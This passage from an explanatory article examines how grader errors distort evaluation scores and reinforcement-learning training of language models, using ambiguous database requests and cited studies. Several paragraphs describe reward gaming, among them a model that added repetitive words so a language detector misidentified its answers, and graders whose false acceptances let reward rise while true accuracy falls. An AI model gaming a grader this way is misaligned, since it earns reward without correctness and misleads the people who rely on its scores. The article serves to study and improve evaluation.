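2. Scores with and without those items. X has 63% with them and 90% without, while Y has 80% both times.
3. The acceptance rule, such as "matches the stored query" or "correct under any reasonable reading", with the version of the reference list or tests.
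4. The grader's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals and the number of human labels. For a corrected score, this includes the method and whether the systems shared a calibration sample.
5. Any changes in rank. X is second by the stored references but first on the clear items and under any reasonable reading.

Scores on the clear items alone can be misleading. Deleting the ambiguous items happens to give the right ranking here because X is equally good at both kinds, but another system might handle clear requests well and choose absurd readings of unclear ones. The two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev let evaluators report both results. Zhu, Choi and their colleagues think the version that keeps the unclear wording is closer to what users of real database systems type.

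Evaluators should also state which sources of uncertainty their confidence intervals cover, as Fiedler recommends. An interval that reflects only the number of test items will be too narrow if the evaluator estimated the grader's error rates from 50 labels. When two systems answered the same items, the interval for the difference in their scores should use the paired results. If the grader is poor or its error rates differ a lot between systems, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

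### When the same grader supplies training rewards

Many developers now train models with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to each request, and a grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm called GRPO then computes

advantage = (reward − mean reward for this request) / standard deviation of these rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

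Suppose the data assistant writes ten lists for the request about the top five customers, using each reading as often as analysts do: five lists use reading A (revenue over the calendar year), two use B, two use C and one uses D. The grader accepts only the A lists. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each A list has an advantage of +1 and every other list has −1. Training therefore makes the five other lists less likely, even though they are also correct.

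If training continues until the assistant always uses reading A, its measured score rises from 0.50 to 1, although its true accuracy was 1 throughout. The assistant has only learned which reading the benchmark's author preferred. That may be useful if most users share the preference, but a manager who wants the customers with the most orders is now less likely to get them.

### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

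Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of graders that make mistakes in this kind of training and concluded that the type of mistake matters more than the error rate. A mistake is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the answer or the request, such as the answer's format. This distinction comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

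If mistakes are random, the expected reward is q₁ for a correct answer and 1 − q₀ for an incorrect one. The difference is q₀ + q₁ − 1, the same factor that shrinks the gap between systems in an evaluation. When it is positive, correct answers receive higher rewards on average, so training still pushes the model towards them, but with a weaker signal. At zero the rewards contain no information about correctness, and below zero they favour incorrect answers.

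Models can learn even when many rewards are wrong at random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a difference of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random mistakes lowered final accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rate. They used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and either can turn slower learning into a permanent loss of accuracy.

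### How often graders reject correct answers in training

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a common rule-based grader rejects correct answers. A model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The grader rejected about 226,000 answers that had the required format. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference answer, and it counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

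The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. The collection yielded about a million answers, most of which the grader apparently accepted. If the accepted answers were correct, the grader rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, which is close to the rate Huang and colleagues found for strong models.

Most of the rejected correct answers differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. For example, the reference might include words where the answer had only symbols, or one might give an interval and the other an inequality. These problems usually have one correct answer that people can write in several ways, so the result provides little evidence about requests with several readings.

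False negatives are especially harmful when the grader rejects every answer to a problem. All the rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in one training run, the grader found no correct answer for about 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35%. Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, using TinyV during training raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%.

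Huang and colleagues got a similar gain by having a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. Average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and more training did not close the gap. So false negatives from real graders can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning, perhaps because many of them occur on particular problems and the model can't avoid them by writing its answers differently.

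### Systematic mistakes can remove a kind of answer

When a grader always rejects one kind of valid answer, the model can get more reward by giving another kind. Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756". They deliberately added mistakes to a grader that had the correct results. In one experiment, the grader rejected every correct answer that contained a common symbol for displaying equations. The models stopped using the symbol, then learned the arithmetic and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect grader.

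In a more extreme experiment, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Almost no correct answers earned a reward at first, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3-7B kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. Egashira and colleagues classify the effect on accuracy as a delay, but the accuracy score doesn't reflect how much worse a model that now answers in Chinese is for an English-speaking user.

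Switching formats worked because the same number can be written in many ways. It doesn't help if the grader rejects all correct answers in some subject. The model gets no useful signal there and can at best stay at its current level. An ambiguous request could lead to either result. If the model sometimes uses the reading in the reference, training will favour that reading over the others. If it never does, every answer gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the request.

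Wrongly accepted outputs can do more damage. If a model can produce a feature that makes the grader accept incorrect answers, training can raise the reward while true accuracy stalls or collapses, even if the grader rarely made such mistakes at the start. One grader can therefore be more accurate than another on a fixed set of answers but worse for training, as Huang and colleagues found. An evaluator who loosens a grader to accept more readings should check that it still rejects incorrect answers before anyone uses it for training.

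### What has been tested with ambiguous requests

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and coding. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Egashira and colleagues used only arithmetic tasks, where every question has one correct result. A model would presumably learn to avoid a rejected reading as it avoids a rejected format, since the algorithm treats both the same way, but those experiments didn't test this.

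In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using questions that each had one stored answer. To find other valid answers, they had five existing models attempt each question 16 times. Four language models then checked whether the text found in each attempt supported its answer. This process found alternatives for 19.0% of 49,938 questions, and for 27.6% of those from the MuSiQue dataset. A reward based on the stored answer alone would have penalised these alternatives.

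Zhang and colleagues instead based the reward on F1 over whole answers, which is highest when the model gives every valid answer and no others. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 46.2 for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model. This shows that training with several answers can work well, but the models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accepting alternatives.

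Saparina and Lapata reward recall on ambiguous questions and mainly precision on clear ones, which discourages the model from inventing readings. With all four customer lists stored, an assistant that gives only list A would score 0.25 and one that gives all four would score 1. Both methods encourage the model to list the possible answers, which helps a user who can choose between them but is less suitable for an assistant that must act on a single reading. The developer of such an assistant could reward any valid answer equally, which would remove the pressure towards the stored reading without requiring a list.

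In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied training on BIRD database questions with their original annotation errors. They evaluated the models on a version of BIRD Mini-Dev with 161 of its 498 items corrected, so that test errors would not hide the effects of training errors. This design is sound, but BIRD's errors include both wrong references and ambiguous questions, which may affect training differently. Training with a wrong reference rewards an incorrect query, while training with a reference that covers only one reading of an ambiguous question rewards a correct query and penalises other correct ones.

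A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same ambiguous requests, one with a single stored answer for each request and the other with all the valid answers, and record how often each copy uses each reading before and after training. Accuracy alone would not show the effect, because a model that has dropped every reading but one can still be right every time.

Until someone has done this for a particular task, developers can list the valid answers to ambiguous training requests or leave those requests out, and they can have a second grader recheck a sample of rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, since those outputs change as the model trains. They also recommend tracking a more trustworthy measure of accuracy alongside the training reward, and separately naming the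 grader used for the final evaluation. If the same grader with the same single references supplies both the rewards and the final score, the model will appear to improve whenever it adopts the reference author's habits.
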